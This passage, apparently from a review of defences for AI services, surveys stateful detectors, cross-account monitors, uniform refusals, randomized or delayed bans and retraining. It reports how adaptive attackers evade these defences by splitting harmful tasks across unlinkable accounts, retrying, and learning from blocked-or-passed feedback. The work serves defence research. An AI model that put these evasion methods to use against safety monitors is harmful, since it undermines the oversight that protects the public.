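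Later systems tried to work no matter how many accounts an attacker used. One of them, Blacklight, compares each query with recent queries from all users and rejects it if it is too similar. In tests by Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, Blacklight stopped every standard attack. The researchers then let the attacker use the rejections to learn how different the next query had to be. For every combination of dataset and rejection system they tested, at least one adaptive attack succeeded 99% of the time or more. The extra queries would have cost from under $1 to about $18.

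A similarity check is another detector with a boundary that an attacker can search for. Making Blacklight stricter by raising its threshold increased false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every adaptive attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

Honest users also send similar inputs. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of a series of stills from one security camera. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues that comparing a query with individual earlier queries is prone to false alarms and vulnerable to adaptive attackers. A programmer may submit the same file to a language model forty times with small corrections, and a company may send thousands of copies of one template. Looking for similarity only among blocked requests would avoid flagging most of these users, but it would still flag someone who rewords a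 wrongly refused question.

Another approach flags accounts that send many queries near the classifier's decision boundary, where an attacker learns the most from each reply. But *Enhancing Stateful Detection* points out that an attacker who can place queries there is probably already close to success.

None of these methods detects an attack while someone is preparing it on another system. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest also training the classifier on attacks developed against other models. In their test, this cut the success rate of one such attack from 59% to 16%, but raised the classifier's error rate on ordinary images from 7.8% to 14.6%. McKenzie and colleagues tested an attacker who used a substitute for the real detection stack, and who would therefore leave no trail on the real one until the finished attack reached it. They recommend that developers avoid building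 detectors from publicly available models, so that a good substitute is harder to find.

### Monitoring across accounts

Closing one account at a time does little against an attacker with hundreds, so some researchers look for patterns that connect accounts. This is series-level monitoring in its broadest form. The monitor that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built works in four steps:

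1. An ordinary monitor scores each request for suspiciousness.
2. The system groups the conversation with similar conversations from any account.
3. Each group keeps a record of its most suspicious members.
4. When one request looks very suspicious, or a group has accumulated enough evidence, a language model examines the related conversations together and decides whether to refuse the current request.

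Few requests reach the fourth step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no added delay.

The researchers tested the defence on hacking tasks that an attacking program had split across accounts. A weaker model planned the attack and gave a stronger model small jobs that looked like ordinary engineering. The weaker model could solve none of the tasks alone, but it could solve up to 40% of them with this method. An ordinary monitor caught these attacks only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack.

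The table compares the two monitors on simulated traffic. A campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
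| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The improvement is modest, and it shrinks as harmless traffic grows. Attacks on a large commercial service are probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred. The false-alarm rate of 1.47% is also high, about 30 times the rate at which Anthropic's final production system flagged live traffic. A service with a million harmless conversations a day would refuse 14,700 of them.

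Results were more encouraging in a two-month red-team exercise, in which six people with full access to the monitor made more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user names. They found that varying file names and vocabulary could scatter an attack across several groups and delay its review, so the researchers changed the design. The attackers also tended to reuse variations of the same jailbreak after switching accounts. The monitor flagged their requests more often as related activity accumulated across sessions, even though the researchers had not designed it to catch ordinary jailbreaks.

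This is direct evidence that attackers can still be traced after changing accounts. But it comes from six people attacking a research system, and an attacker who knew about the monitor could make successive attempts less alike. Doing so takes effort and makes learning harder, because an attacker learns most from comparing two attempts that differ in only one way.

Brown and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty targets. The attackers split the operation into small tasks that looked innocent or defensive, and Anthropic identified it by combining evidence from separate sessions. The case shows that such investigations can work, but not what share of operations Anthropic catches or how much damage attackers do before they are caught.

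### When nothing connects the accounts

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies the hardest case for such a monitor. The attacker splits a harmful task into requests that are each acceptable, sends them from accounts the provider can't connect, and combines the answers elsewhere. Honest users also ask for the same functionality for their own reasons.

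Suppose three accounts request parts A, B and C respectively. They may belong to one attacker or to three strangers, and the provider's records could be identical in both cases. Any monitor limited to those records would have to treat the two cases alike. A better language model doesn't help, because the records don't show who receives the answers.

How much a monitor can achieve then depends on whether it can recognize honest users. Sun and colleagues calculated the best possible results on 91 programming tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same functions. If the harmless requests come from familiar groups of users and the attacker's come from new accounts, a monitor can stop every attack made in a single attempt while refusing about 0.8% of the harmless requests. If honest users also have new accounts, it has to refuse 17.5% to do the same.

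Even the favourable result disappears when the attacker can retry. If the defence is limited to refusing 1% of these harmless requests, the attack success rate with familiar users rises to 37% when the attacker has two attempts at each part, and to 92% with sixteen. In a separate experiment, an attacker saw only whether each attempt was blocked or passed, and used this to learn which wording and type of account to use. Its median success rate was 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for an attacker who never changed approach.

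The practical defences did no better. In a setting that favoured the defence, two of them held attack success on the first attempt to 8.75% and 0%, but a single retry raised both rates to almost 99%.

Different test conditions may explain why these findings seem to conflict with the gains that Brown and colleagues report. Sun and colleagues included harmless requests for the same functions as the attacker's and allowed very few false alarms. Under those conditions, their adaptation of Brown's method blocked nothing. Brown and colleagues tolerated more false alarms, and their attack fragments kept traces of a common purpose.

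The impossibility result also doesn't transfer directly to an ordinary jailbreak search. In such a search, the attacker wants a forbidden answer, so each attempt contains the harmful request in some disguise, and many attempts trigger a block. That gives the defender evidence that harmless fragments don't provide. The result applies to attackers who split their work into such fragments, and to monitors that rely only on the content of requests.

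Sun and colleagues conclude that defenders need information beyond the requests themselves, or some limit on what attackers can do with the answers. Their suggestions include reliable links between identities, payment, rate limits and restricted tools. They acknowledge that these measures make access harder.

Privacy is a serious objection to all monitoring of this kind. Connecting accounts means storing conversations, or summaries of them, and comparing people who have nothing to do with each other. Partly for this reason, Chen and colleagues stored compact numerical descriptions instead of images, at an estimated cost of no more than $0.14 per user per month. This storage is affordable, but the descriptions are still a record of what each person did. A provider can delete the records sooner, but an attacker may then avoid detection by spacing out attempts.

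### Refusals that look the same

Identical refusals keep the attacker from learning which layer blocked an attempt, which was the source of almost all the information in the four-layer calculation. McKenzie and colleagues recommend giving all refusals the same format and response time.

This is harder than using one error message. An input classifier can refuse before the model writes anything, while an output classifier acts later, so the service would have to delay the fast refusals to hide the difference. It would also have to replace the model's own refusals, which vary in wording, with a fixed message. Many services display an answer as the model writes it, so a user whose answer stops halfway knows that the request passed the input classifier. The service could hold back the text until the output classifier has checked it, but as Sun and colleagues point out, that delays the answer.

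Evidence from attempts to copy models suggests that withholding feedback slows attackers without stopping them. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (Kumar and Mehta, 2017) describes attackers copying commercial prediction models by querying them. Attackers who received confidence scores could often reconstruct a model with relatively few queries. Without the scores, they could still do it but needed up to 100 times as many queries. Evading a detector is a different task, so the factor of 100 may not carry over.

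For detection stacks, the benefit of identical refusals is still supported mostly by reasoning, because no experiment here has changed only that feature. The reasoning is strong for an attacker who works through the layers in order, but weaker for the attack by Davies and colleagues, which needed only to know whether each attempt was blocked or passed. A service can't easily hide a block, since the user can tell that no answer came. It could return a plausible but false answer instead, but an honest user who triggered a false alarm might act on it.

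Legitimate users also need to know why a request failed. A pharmacist who gets an unexplained refusal can't tell whether to add context, appeal or try another service. The provider can partly meet this need without revealing which layer blocked the request. It could name the policy that applied, using the same words whichever detector acted, and offer human review. Naming the policy gives an attacker some information, but someone asking about nerve agents already knows which policy applies.

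### Random and delayed responses

Reversing some verdicts at random would make each reply less reliable, so an attacker would have to repeat tests to find the boundary. If a detector reversed 10% of its verdicts, a reply that would have carried one bit of information would carry at most 0.53 bits. The attacker would need only roughly twice as many queries, but the detector would refuse a tenth of the harmless requests it would otherwise pass and let through a tenth of the attacks it would otherwise block.

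A defender could limit the damage by randomizing only the verdicts near the threshold, but the attacker could then search slightly farther from it. The random choice must also stay the same for each text, or the attacker can resend a blocked request until it passes, as happened with the SAGE defence.

Delaying the punishment avoids these errors because the detector's verdicts don't change. When a system bans an account immediately, the attacker learns which query triggered the ban. Chen and colleagues suggest waiting for a random number of further queries, or until the total reaches the next number on a fixed schedule.

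They calculated that, in their image system, an attacker who chose queries carefully could learn about 5.6 bits from each immediate ban. If bans came only when an account's query count reached a power of two, each would reveal at most 4.4 bits. But the attacker could also make up to twice as many queries per account, so a direct attack might need only half as many accounts. A finer schedule would allow at most 10% more queries, but its upper limit of 6.7 bits per ban is above the 5.6 bits for immediate bans.

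These are calculations, and Chen and colleagues did not test delayed bans against an attacker. The delay is more dangerous for a language model, because someone the system has already identified as an attacker could use the extra time to get a harmful answer. The provider could block the dangerous requests in the meantime, but those blocks would again give the attacker feedback.

Slowing the replies is a simpler defence. A one-second delay per query would add about a week to an attack of 660,000 queries from a single account, but less than two hours if the attacker split the queries across 100 accounts working at once.

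### Retraining between attacks

Retraining can make what the attacker has learned out of date. It is also the closest equivalent to the repairs in Lohn's model. Without such a repair, a banned attacker loses only an account.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tested whether a detector first trained on a month of data could keep up with changing jailbreaks by retraining every week. The researchers retrained one version on people's labels for each week's prompts and another on labels from the previous week's detector. The two versions performed almost equally well, so a developer may not need people to label every prompt, which the researchers consider prohibitively expensive. They also propose retraining only on uncertain examples to save computation.

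The researchers attribute this success to how slowly jailbreaks changed, which meant the old detector could still correctly label most of each week's new attacks. If an adaptive attacker searched for and found inputs that the detector confidently mislabelled as harmless, retraining on those labels would reinforce the mistake.

Weekly updates may also be too slow. Complete attacks on Anthropic's oldest design took an average of 27 hours to find. At that pace, a skilled attacker could find one in three or four working days and use it for the rest of the week.

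*Rapid Response* (2024) studies quicker repairs based on a few examples of each new attack. It measures whether the updated defence stops the observed attack, whether it also stops unseen variations, and how many harmless requests it refuses. Stopping unseen variations matters most against an adaptive attacker, who will respond to a repair by changing the attack. Counting refused harmless requests shows whether the repair has overcorrected, as Zhang and colleagues' retrained detector did when it began flagging harmless pop-ups.

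*Rapid Response* assumes that the developer can recognize a jailbroken answer after the system has failed to block it. This is plausible, because a later check can use a larger model, more time and the rest of the account's history. But by then the attacker already has the first harmful answers, which may be enough if they wanted a single dangerous secret. The developer also has to find the successful attack among millions of ordinary conversations, and if the later check misses it too, the developer won't know that there is anything to repair.
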